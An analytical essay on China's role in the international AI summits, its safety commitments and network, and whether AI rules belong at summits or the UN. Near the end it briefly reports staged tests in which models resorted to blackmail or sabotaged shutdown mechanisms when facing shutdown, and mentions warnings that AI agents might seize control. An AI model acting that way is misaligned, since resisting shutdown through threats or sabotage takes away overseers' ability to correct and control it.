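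The network's own activities have moved closer to testing. In July 2026 it held a private discussion in Shanghai with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, including visitors from Britain and the United States. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) records that Yao presented his university's work on safety tests and automated evaluation. He described three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long-running systems, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own thinking. The participants also discussed what role safety institutes should have, a question CnAISDA's members were still working out for their own network nearly a year and a half after its launch.

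### What the Chinese companies promised

The seventeen Chinese companies that made safety commitments in December 2024 also included Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group. CAICT organised the effort with an industry alliance that it helps to run and that the industry ministry guides. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thought the Chinese text had probably drawn directly on the Seoul commitments. The companies that signed the Chinese and Seoul commitments all promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, to tell the public what the models can and cannot do, and to use AI to address the world's most pressing problems.

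The resemblance is weaker in the part that matters most for catastrophic risk. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not bring its risks below them. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain no such promise. Companies set their own "realistic" baselines for risk and do not have to take any particular action if a model exceeds them. The priorities for testing include reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law, but do not mention weapons.

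In July 2025, members of the network issued an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference. The additions cover international cooperation and the misuse of frontier AI.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese companies, December 2024 | CnAISDA version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Baselines that each company sets | Baselines that each company sets |
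| If a model exceeds them | No development or release unless the company can reduce the risk | No specific consequence | No specific consequence |
| Misuse | Assess foreseeable misuse | Not named | Assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings |
| Loss of control | Not named | Study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Not named |

The December text included a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots, which made it more explicit about control than the Seoul text. The version that CnAISDA's members issued omits this promise (bottom row), which is unexpected because loss of control is the danger that Yao and Xue have stressed most. The drafters may have thought the broader wording about frontier risks covered it. Even so, a group that had hoped to strengthen this part of the text seems to have ended up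 with a weaker version.

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere also complied unevenly. CAICT said it would put the new framework into practice through disclosure and testing, and its promises may matter more than most because it is affiliated with a ministry. Singer says an earlier pledge by the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

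### From New Delhi to Shanghai, 2026

By the New Delhi summit the agenda had moved well away from catastrophic risk, but Chinese experts who cared about it still came. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) reports that the institute's Liang Zheng took part in several rounds of preparatory talks for his working group, and that his colleague Wang Jingyu met researchers from Oxford and joined the dialogue on frontier safety.

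The Chinese government thus trusted the institute Xue leads to supply experts for an official summit. But the institute did not describe Liang's recommendations in its account, and they may have had nothing to do with frontier risk. Wang's dialogue was clearly about frontier risk, but it was a side event.

Chinese experts also discussed these risks outside the summits. The scientists' dialogue that began at Ditchley held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, after sessions in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. According to Tsinghua AIR, the participants warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some kinds of cyberattack that now require a state. In March, after talks with the Brookings Institution in Munich, Tsinghua University's CISS had published essays on how terrorists and criminals might misuse frontier AI. Such misuse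 may be easier for China and the United States to discuss than loss of control, because both governments already regard these groups as enemies and neither has to admit that its own companies' models are dangerous.

Xue returned to loss of control in an interview published by People's Daily at the end of July 2026 and translated by the newsletter Pekingnology. He sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control, and broader effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning". He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while the broader social effects were only starting. He also said governments have to prepare in advance because a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami", whereas societies once had decades to absorb one.

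He particularly feared that AI would start to improve itself repeatedly without human engineers. Nobody could then know how capable it might become, and he said people must avoid reaching that stage. He noted that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer and returned to the danger of self-improvement.

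Xue argued that China has a duty to help find the way forward on AI because it is now among the industry's leaders. In earlier industrial revolutions, he said, Europe and America led and had to work out how to live with the new technology, which reached China only once it was mature. He praised China's record warmly and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance for now.

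Eighteen months earlier, Fu had said that controlling AI depended on the two countries working together. Xue described Chinese leadership that could go ahead without much American help, which is a considerable change. The interviewer dwelt on the wisdom of the Party and of Xi, which may have encouraged this. In the translated interview, Xue did not mention the AI summits, and the institutions he discussed were the United Nations and the new organisation that China had proposed. He evidently still feared loss of control, but no longer presented the summits as a way to prevent it.

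### A small group with good connections

The same few people were involved in many of these efforts. Yao helped convene the Ditchley dialogue, co-wrote the joint article and spoke at CnAISDA's 2026 meeting. Xue also co-wrote the article, helped build CnAISDA and leads the institute that sent experts to New Delhi. Singer and colleagues describe "a small but powerful group" whose concerns are a minority position in Chinese AI policy, where development comes first. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions.

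According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese frontier AI companies generally treat safety as legal compliance rather than a research priority, and regulators still concentrate on information security and online content. Some of the people Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left companies with less computing power for testing.

The summits may also make the group look larger than it is. Western organisers want Chinese guests who share their worries, so they invite Yao, Zeng or Fu, and foreign delegates hear far more about loss of control than they would at a typical Chinese AI company. Guests chosen this way are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. They also gain standing at home from the invitations, though that doesn't make them insincere.

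Chinese scientists also discuss these risks with domestic audiences. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examined statements that were mostly in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, often from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. It acknowledges, however, that some experts may talk about safety to join an international class of far-sighted scientists. Interest also extends beyond the scientists who sign joint letters. In the same weeks as the Ditchley dialogue, Concordia AI recorded a large survey of alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) by senior figures who had not signed the statement. Separately, a team at Fudan warned that very advanced AI agents might try to seize control of the world.

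The group's official connections are a better answer to the objection than its size. Besides advising the State Council, Xue chaired a science ministry committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms required that AI always be under human control, and almost the same phrase appeared two years later in the Initiative and in Wu's speech at Bletchley. Other officials may have arrived at the phrase independently, but it is the clearest case of the group's language appearing in a national position. Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance. In 2024 Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work, which is not evidence that Xi shares Yao's fears.

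The leadership has since used stronger language of its own. After a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the official account referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the experts behind CnAISDA might have influenced this. Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control also makes it harder to dismiss the concern as one held only by academics who travel abroad.

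The group's access to officials has so far influenced official language more than binding rules. Since 2023, the group has called for frontier developers to be required to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and to prove that a model will stay within agreed red lines before releasing it. China has no public requirement to do either. Foreign governments can talk at a summit to Yao or Xue, whose advice can reach ministers, but neither man can promise that DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model.

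## Whether the turn from safety to development was a gain or a loss

Only the first two summits had a main agenda that favored the Chinese experts who feared loss of control. In Paris, the French hosts put "Action" in the summit's title and mostly meant getting more people to use AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India continued in the same direction. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a move away from AI safety as "the organizing frame" and towards spreading the technology and its benefits for development.

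China had been asking for more attention to access and development since before Bletchley, and its envoys talked mostly about those subjects at both later summits. So most Chinese commentary on the turn to development is favourable, or at least untroubled. But some Chinese experts thought companies and governments were neglecting safety, and a Fudan team that favours development blamed the West for playing down safety.

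### The Chinese press on Paris

China Daily's editorial *Cooperation vital to keep the genie in the bottle* (2025), published on the last day of the Paris summit, called the results of the first two summits "only symbolic". It described Paris as "solution-oriented" and listed its wider themes, including public interest AI, culture and the future of work. This was blunt for a state newspaper, since China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. It was also a little unfair to Seoul, where companies had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce. But when the think tank IAPS reviewed the summit series a year after the editorial, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, several of those companies had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

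The Paris statement was also non-binding, so it was symbolic by the same standard. The paper wrote that AI's "risks and legitimate concerns" had brought people to Paris, and it did not suggest that danger had become less important.

Three days later, Cao (2025) wrote in China Daily's *China pursues AI to benefit all* that, according to analysts, the American refusal to sign gave China's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". The article quotes two analysts, neither of whom mentions the refusal in the quoted remarks. Yasir Habib Khan, who runs a research institute in Pakistan, said China's policies reflected the interests of developing countries. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for treating technology as a resource for everyone.

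Presumably the reasoning was that China could present itself as the country that shares, since Vance had promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide" and DeepSeek had just released a cheap, open model that anyone could use. That was a real diplomatic opening, but Cao names no government that took more interest in the Initiative because Washington had stayed out, and the text that other governments did sign came from France.

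Xinhua's reporters asked about safety more directly in *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025). Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua, told them that development and safety complement each other, and that people emphasise safety to "create a better environment for development". Xie Minxi, executive director of Anyuan AI (the Chinese name of Concordia AI), praised Chinese companies for opening their models to outside scrutiny and local adaptation, but warned that nobody had yet worked out how to balance openness with security.

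Zeng Yi was less comfortable, telling the state broadcaster CGTN that many companies now "choose not to talk about ethics and safety", which he considered "completely wrong" (ap Dafydd, 2025, *Paris AI Summit*). He thought a developer could make AI very powerful and still keep it safe. He was criticizing companies, so his remarks can't easily be read as an attack on the French agenda.

The reporter, Iolo ap Dafydd, told viewers that the Paris declaration seemed to have antagonised Britain by ignoring the consensus reached at Bletchley about the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Chinese state television had aired a safety objection to a text that China had just signed. In the same broadcast, Xue Lan said people could still decide how far to go with AI and "how quickly should we go", while most of the leaders in Paris were discussing how to go faster.

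### How it looked to Chinese participants

Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, described the Chinese government delegation as low-key despite Zhang Guoqing's rank. Chinese participants noticed the change of tone. The European Union now seemed to them ready to join the AI race, so they expected fiercer competition for computing power, talent and money.

Some of them thought the safety debate might enter a "cooling-off period". Scientists would continue to study the risks, but politicians would not act without stronger evidence that existential dangers were close or had already begun to appear. They were forecasting this rather than hoping for it, and their forecast implies that the debate could intensify again if the evidence changed.

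Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some of the Chinese visitors, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed about safety. A few saw an opening for China to work with Europe, though most doubted it. Some Chinese experts worried that if the West kept excluding China from its testing arrangements, China would build a rival system and AI governance would fragment, as internet and data governance had.

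For people with that worry, a weaker safety agenda had mixed effects. It made a testing network that had left China out less important, but it also made agreement on shared tests less likely. A Chinese laboratory would need such tests if it wanted foreigners to trust its results.

Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety for the Paris summit, even though that summit moved on from frontier risk. The organisers added them to the list on the official website two days before it began, without an announcement. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French alliance for sustainable AI.

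### New Delhi as a contest for position

Chinese commentators focused mainly on India when they wrote about the New Delhi summit. In Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025), published before China had confirmed that it would attend, Zhu Rongsheng of the AI Insight Think Tank said India had invited China because it wanted more influence and could raise its standing by hosting both of the leading AI powers while presenting itself as neutral. He added that India wanted better relations with China, and that its shortage of computing power, which American export restrictions had worsened, forced it to look abroad for partners.

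Lin Minwang, a South Asia specialist at Fudan, placed India in the second or third tier of AI countries. He credited it with plenty of entry-level technical talent and a favourable international position, and thought its large datasets and many possible uses for AI offered room to cooperate with China. A summit on development was more useful for the kind of cooperation Lin had in mind than one on catastrophic risk. Neither he nor Zhu mentioned frontier risk in the quoted remarks.

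ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026), a survey of Chinese press and online comment by the scholar Sana Hashmi, found much the same preoccupation. One online commentator called the summit a "global tech party". Chen Xiaoyang, a correspondent for the state newspaper Guangming Daily, weighed the rush of foreign investment in India against the country's limited energy, water, chips and senior researchers. Commentators liked the challenge to Western dominance but doubted that India could turn a successful conference into technological leadership. No one in the survey regrets the loss of the safety agenda, but Hashmi was asking how China saw India, and a different question might have turned up someone who did.

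CGTN welcomed the turn to development most warmly. Three days after the leaders' session, it said that the Indian and Chinese approaches let emerging economies "bypass Western-centric ethics" and concentrate on poverty and infrastructure. That is a poor description of the New Delhi summit, where Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said that technology must stay under human control and asked for global standards for labelling AI-generated content and for safety rules that outsiders could check. Chinese officials also use the phrase about human control, so the concern is hardly unique to the West.

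Chinese attendance was thin for a summit whose theme suited China so well. IAPS found that the delegation was smaller than in Paris, gave fewer public speeches and mostly repeated old positions. It suggested the Chinese New Year as one possible reason. DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), instead read the contrast with the more visible American and allied delegations as a sign of intensifying competition.

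The holiday is a simpler explanation than competition for China's lower-level delegation. India did join the American-led Pax Silica alliance the day after Chen Jiachang spoke, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*. But the United States and China were already rivals a year earlier, when China sent a vice premier to Paris, and China's relations with India were improving by 2026.

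### Sovereign AI and the third way

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, two scholars who follow the summits closely, discussed the New Delhi meeting on a podcast in March 2026. The summary, CGAIG's *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026), is a list of topics with timings. "The Strategic Pivot from Security to Development" takes up less than two minutes, and India's "third way" nearly four. Another topic is how to keep "sovereign AI", meaning a country's control over its own AI, from turning into technological protectionism. The headings do not show whether either speaker regretted the pivot, but the timings suggest that they were more interested in its consequences for India and the Global South than in the pivot itself.

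That summer, Jiang's team published *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang 2026), which devotes a chapter to the summit and describes a shift from the "safety-first priorities" of Bletchley and Seoul to innovation and practical use. According to the chapter, India was moving from large national models to small ones built for particular jobs. Nandan Nilekani, who designed India's digital identity system, compared this to making useful appliances instead of building the biggest power generator.

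The Indian government also pays for a shared pool of AI chips. Private companies run the chips, and the government decides who may use them. Jiang's team thought other developing countries could copy the arrangement to give start-ups and universities computing power they could not otherwise afford.

But the team was much less impressed by the summit itself. It expected Western technology companies to capture developing countries' markets cheaply, whatever those countries said about autonomy. It saw a conflict between India's language of inclusion and its strict controls at home. It also noted that the summit had produced no binding mechanism, and that the world still lacked a workable framework for AI's "ethical, security, and employment shocks". This is a serious criticism from supporters of a development agenda, because it means New Delhi set safety aside without achieving much for development.

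The participants also disagreed about what "sovereign AI" meant. CGTN took it to mean that countries should control their own data, computing power and cultural narratives. According to IAPS, India used the term to mean building its own capability, and France used it to mean independence from concentrated technological power. For the American delegation, it meant owning and using the best available technology, which in practice would be American chips and models under local control.

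The turn to development did not simply favour China, because talk of access and adoption also gave the United States an opportunity to sell its AI. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, but it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and came to that summit with programmes to help other countries adopt American AI.

China has a similar offer. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a Fudan team that includes Jiang, presents Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a sovereign AI system covering every layer of the technology. One of the companies involved, Skyvast Cloud, runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A user can keep running an open model after its supplier leaves, so relying on one may be a milder form of dependence than renting a closed model, though the same argument does not extend to the chips.

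### What frontier safety lost

IAPS pointed out that the New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI. Its preamble begins from the principle of welfare and happiness for all (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). According to DGA Group, a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed.

The companies' promises changed even more. At Seoul, companies had promised limits on risk. In New Delhi, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian companies instead agreed to publish anonymised statistics about how people use AI and to improve testing in languages that developers tend to neglect. These measures are useful, especially in a country with 22 official languages, but they would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

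The turn to development came at an odd time, because leaders of major AI companies were predicting very rapid progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could arrive within five years. Anyone who believed them had more reason to discuss loss of control than in 2023.

Chinese experts still discussed frontier risk at side events in both cities, and they can learn a good deal from foreign colleagues there. But ministers do not negotiate at side events, and companies do not make promises there that journalists will later check.

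### Who played safety down?

In July 2026, Yao's team wrote that Western countries had "gradually de-emphasized AI safety in their international agendas". They cited the changed themes of the Paris and New Delhi summits, the new names of the British and American safety institutes, and a G7 statement on AI and prosperity.

New Delhi does not belong on that list. India is not a Western country, and China endorsed both summits' texts. The same chapter says that development has become the main theme of AI policy around the world. The team calls it the "coordinated advancement of development and security" when China gives development more weight, but describes Western governments that do the same as playing safety down.

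The distinction has some merit. Britain and the United States had led the safety agenda and then dropped much of it, while China had always put development alongside safety and so had less to abandon. But no Chinese envoy is on record as trying to restore the frontier-risk language in Paris or New Delhi.

The team does take the gravest risks seriously. It calls security a "bottom-line issue", even as capacity-building and access become more prominent. In the Chinese edition, Jiang and his co-authors under Yao want governments to agree on red lines for "intolerable" (不可容忍) risks, including:

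- highly autonomous systems that escape control
- autonomous weapons that misjudge a situation
- AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, especially power grids, financial systems and space systems

They recommend flexible, country-specific rules for less sensitive uses and want people to keep the final say over systems involved in strategic decisions.

Some of their evidence is the kind that Chinese visitors to Paris had said politicians would need. They describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in real software during a month of restricted testing, faster than people could repair them. They also cite staged tests in which one model resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when it faced shutdown, and another sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. The staged tests do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

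### Does "development and safety together" settle the matter?

Participants in this debate disagree about whether safety or development is more urgent, and about what a summit is for. Hardly any of them oppose safety, and none oppose development.

Those who welcome the turn point out that most countries have too little AI. One of their best examples is Sunflower, a model that a Ugandan team built on Alibaba's open Qwen 3. It works in 31 Ugandan languages and has uses in health care and education. No summit produced Sunflower, but a summit about access at least deals with the problem its makers faced, whereas one about hypothetical superintelligence would have done little to help them.

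Those who regret the turn can answer that many other meetings deal with development, while very few bring heads of government together with the companies that build frontier models. A country with no AI industry can still suffer if a model built elsewhere helps criminals shut down its power grid. Zeng and Xue worry that safety work will come too late, but they do not oppose access for poor countries.

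The aims of safety and development overlap. Yao's team argues that developing countries are the most exposed to deepfakes, data theft and cyberattacks because they have the weakest defences. It recommends training them to evaluate AI systems and sharing tools and threat warnings with them. China and the countries of Southeast Asia have agreed to promote an AI safety network that would cover deepfake detection and emergency response. This kind of capacity-building is safety work, but it would not let a government in Southeast Asia stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from losing control of a model.

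Supporters of the slogan also mean different things by it. Shen values safety because it helps development, which leaves it unclear what should happen when safety hinders development. Zeng makes a technical claim, that powerful AI can also be safe. He may well be right, but he also says many companies do not try to make it safe. Jiang's team writes that leaders in frontier technology now widely regard development and security as complementary, but its source, a 2023 news report about Altman asking American senators to regulate AI, is thin support for a consensus.

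Yao's team is more candid in places. It lists the conflict between technological progress and control of risk as one of the main unsolved problems of governance. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, that by the time people can see a technology's harms, the technology is no longer easy to change, and says there is no settled answer about when to intervene. In August 2026 Yao analysed the chair's statement from that year's World AI Conference for Xinhua, and the balance between development and security was still one of his four main themes, according to CGAIG's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026).

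The red lines are the most serious attempt to get past the slogan, because they put safety first for a few extreme dangers and give development more freedom everywhere else. But the team does not propose a threshold for when a system has crossed a line, or name anyone to test it. Elsewhere the report urges China to put development at the core of AI governance and to keep the subject from being treated mainly as a security problem. It also calls for exporting open models such as DeepSeek's and for banning AI attacks on power grids, but does not say what China should do with an open model capable of such an attack.

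## Whether global rules belong in the summits or in the United Nations

In the week after the Bletchley summit, Chinese experts were already discussing where governments could agree on red lines for AI. Zeng Yi, who had just returned from the summit, told Huanqiu that only the United Nations was really suitable for AI governance of the deepest, broadest and most inclusive kind. His position leaves room for other forums to do narrower work, and he wanted the next summit to be bigger.

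Chinese diplomats call the UN the "main channel" (主渠道) for governing AI, meaning that it should have the leading role. The phrase implies that there are other channels, but there is disagreement about what they are for and whether the summits are among them.

### The argument for the main channel

The argument for the UN starts with its membership. Sun Xiaobo, who led the Chinese side in the 2025 talks with Britain and has since become the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, gave the fullest recent official version at a UN meeting in Xi'an. He called the UN "the most universal, representative, and authoritative international organization" (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). Nearly every country is a member, so nobody has to decide which countries to invite.

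Jiang and his co-authors, Fudan scholars working under Yao, argue that an exclusive group cannot deal adequately with AI's risks, however well it writes its rules, because those risks cross borders. They add that rules made without developing countries tend to suit those countries badly. They describe the present arrangement as "a few make the rules and the many bear them" (少数人制定、多数人承受), and think this weakens everyone's reason to comply.

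They also point to the cost of taking part. The UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and various regional bodies all work on AI, with different members and priorities, and a poor country that wants to be heard has to follow all of them with a handful of officials. A summit that moves to a new city every year adds to the cost, whereas most countries already have diplomats at the UN in New York and Geneva.

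The second argument for the United Nations is that countries have equal votes in the General Assembly, where Bolivia's counts as much as America's. Sun asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits". A summit can't easily offer equal decision-making, because even a generous host usually controls the draft, and a small country's main choice at the end is whether to sign.

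The last part of the case for the United Nations is about who sets the mandate. In 2025 the General Assembly set the terms of two new bodies, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The next host of the dialogue will inherit those terms, whereas each summit host chose its own theme. Chinese writers seldom make the argument in quite this way, but it follows from their complaints about British and Western agendas. It should also appeal to people who fear losing control of AI, since that concern lost its place on the summit agenda when the host changed.

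I find that each part of the case has a limit.

General Assembly resolutions are mostly non-binding, so an equal vote does not give Zambia a say over a data centre in California. When China's UN mission held a briefing on AI in July 2026, the Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said that the main obstacle for most African countries was access to computing power, according to China Daily (2026). No voting rule would give them that access. China also gains from the arrangement it recommends, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Its resolution on capacity-building had 143 member states as sponsors or supporters, and it could not count on such support at a meeting of ten American allies.

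### What smaller forums do better

The same Fudan report also provides some of the best evidence for the opposite case. Few countries build frontier models. The report cites Stanford figures for 2024 that credit American institutions with 40 notable models, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with three. Rules about how people use AI need wide support because anyone can download an open model, but rules about training the most powerful systems mainly need agreement among the few governments that have developers of such systems. Involving nearly 200 delegations may only slow that agreement.

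The UN can be very slow. The Fudan team cites the negotiations on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These talks began in 2014 and had produced nothing legally binding when the team published in July 2026. They proceed by consensus, so a few objectors can stop them. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but they left open whether the rules would be binding.

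The consensus rule also complicates the argument that the United Nations is fairer because every country has an equal vote. Under that rule, a single country can block a decision that all the others support. At a summit, a country that dislikes the text can decline to sign without stopping the rest. China did this at Seoul and the United States did it in Paris, and the other governments still issued their statements.

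Scientific cooperation is a more encouraging example. The Fudan team describes the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 as a landmark in cooperation among scientists, and sees such technical work as a politically easy place for rivals to start. The report grew out of an earlier one that governments backed at Bletchley, though the team does not mention this when describing it. It appeared about a year and a half before governments met in Geneva to discuss the UN panel's work. The summits were quicker than the UN here, and their report may have given the UN an example of what such a panel could do.

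### The Fudan proposals

Jiang and his co-authors do not choose between the UN and smaller groups. They advise governments to lower their expectations, because countries differ too much in industry and research for a single demanding set of global rules to be realistic soon. They would begin with "reciprocal negative constraints" (互惠的负向约束), in which each side promises not to do certain things as long as the other doesn't either. They suggest that these cover disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models.

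They then recommend pilot projects in narrow fields. Participants would work out how to test a system and who is responsible when it fails, and others could copy whatever worked. Engineers would play a larger part in these talks than they did in earlier discussions of ethical principles.

Where politics prevents even this, the team suggests "interface cooperation" (接口型合作). Rivals would keep their own systems and rules but agree on data formats, testing tools and ways for models to connect, roughly as two railways with different owners can use the same gauge. The team hopes that small agreements like these will make larger ones possible, or at least stop the world's technology from splitting completely.

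The team also wants more unofficial, or track-two, dialogue among academics and think tanks. Experts can raise subjects that diplomats cannot, and no government loses face if the talks fail. The team compares such talks to a pressure valve for times when official channels are blocked. The Ditchley meetings fit this description.

In the team's plan, the UN would remain the centre of the system, drawing on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and working towards a code of conduct for AI safety. But the team admits that the UN is short of resources, is slow to carry out decisions and has limited ability to coordinate great powers. The team therefore sees the UN as a coordinator and a source of help for developing countries, with smaller groups as an "agile supplement" (敏捷补充).

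A defender of Bletchley might say much the same, but the supplements the team names are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the G20 and regional bodies, not the AI summits. Elsewhere in the report, the Paris and New Delhi meetings appear under the policies of "the United States and the West", not in the passage on international institutions. The team may have left the summits out because they have no permanent membership or staff. It may also see them as Western meetings, even after India hosted one.

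The Fudan team leaves an inconsistency unresolved. It objects to exclusive small groups, but BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation do not admit every country that might like to join. It also hopes that successful pilots will produce a "core governance circle" (核心治理圈) whose practices spread outwards, which sounds much like the "regulatory circle" of developed countries that Jiang objected to in the BRICS report. The difference may be that others would adopt the Fudan practices because they found them useful, not because they were pressed to. That distinction is fair, but practices agreed at a summit could spread in the same way.

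### What officials said from July to October 2026

Officials put less weight on the UN's weaknesses. At the first Global Dialogue on 6 July, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, asked all sides to uphold the UN's role as the main channel and to concentrate on capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also said that countries had the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. He was presumably referring to American pressure over Chinese technology, an issue on which many developing countries would rather not take sides.

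China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, was also in Geneva that week and told a seminar on 7 July that governing AI required stronger international coordination, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Li outranks the vice ministers China sent to Bletchley and New Delhi. But the seminar was separate from the dialogue, and Geneva was also hosting a large AI exhibition with many Chinese companies, so he may have come as much for industry as for the UN.

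Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech was his first known reference to "loss of control" over AI in particular. He had used the term in January about future technologies in general. Loss of control had been a central concern at Bletchley, and Xi raised it at China's own conference.

His meaning is less certain. Arcesati thought the term probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but saw no clear sign that the leadership shared the international safety community's specific worries about alignment. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", because leaders' speeches had usually mentioned safety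 only briefly, near the end. Lu linked the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, and left open whether action would follow.

Xi also said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. In the passages that Sun later quoted, Xi called on countries to "form, at an early date, a global governance framework built on broad consensus". Those two aims are in tension, because broad consensus takes time. The quoted sentence also sets broad consensus as the standard without naming a venue, so one could argue that a summit text with 91 endorsers meets it.

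On 31 July the ambassador to the UN in New York, Fu Cong, told representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations that China saw the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for global governance of AI, China Daily reported. Asked about regulation, he said governments had to balance innovation against risk and that too much regulation would stifle innovation, so he was evidently not asking for a strict global regulator.

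Sun's speech on 27 August went furthest. He called for "universally accepted international rules and coordination mechanisms" and warned that some AI models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. He described the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel as "important platforms" for building consensus. The Chinese delegation at Bletchley had used nearly the same words for that summit, calling it "an important platform for dialogue". When Sun listed what China had done for AI governance since 2023, he included its own initiatives, its UN resolution and its new organisation, but not the declarations it had signed at three summits.

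These officials' silence about the summits is not a rejection, since no summit was under way when they spoke and nobody seems to have asked them about one. But Sun was naming the places where countries build consensus on AI, six months after China had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and he could easily have included the summits. Xue Lan had similarly left them out in his July interview.

### China's own organisation

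China launched the new World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding convention. Fu Cong said it would complement the UN through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and practical uses of AI. On 26 October the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He called AI a "litmus test" for global governance and said the system could not become fairer unless the countries of the Global South built up their abilities together.

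Most of this work overlaps with what the Paris and New Delhi summits took up. A government that wants training or computing power could now turn to a permanent body instead of waiting for the next host's declaration. Nothing in Fu's description suggests that the organisation will test frontier models or set limits on them, so it does not replace the work begun at Bletchley.

The organisation is also hard to reconcile with the argument about hosts, since China proposed it and it is based in Shanghai, outside the UN. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that it was a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, and that she would want to see a broader range of members before believing it had gained traction. It has 29 founding signatories, about as many as the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a number Zeng had thought too small. China can answer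 that any country may join and that members will share in decisions under a convention. At Fu's briefing, Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, welcomed the Shanghai conference but added, possibly as a reminder, that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

### The question of 28 September

On 28 September, after China and the United States had set up a new AI Dialogue, a reporter suggested to Guo that a bilateral mechanism was closer to the American model of governance. The reporter asked whether it marked a shift in China's stance and whether it could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports the exchange.

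Guo said that China "consistently" held that the UN should be the main channel, which amounts to denying a shift, but he did not answer yes or no to either part of the question. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the American side through the government channel. He called these talks an "important pathway" for developing AI for good and an inherent part of a stable relationship between the two countries.

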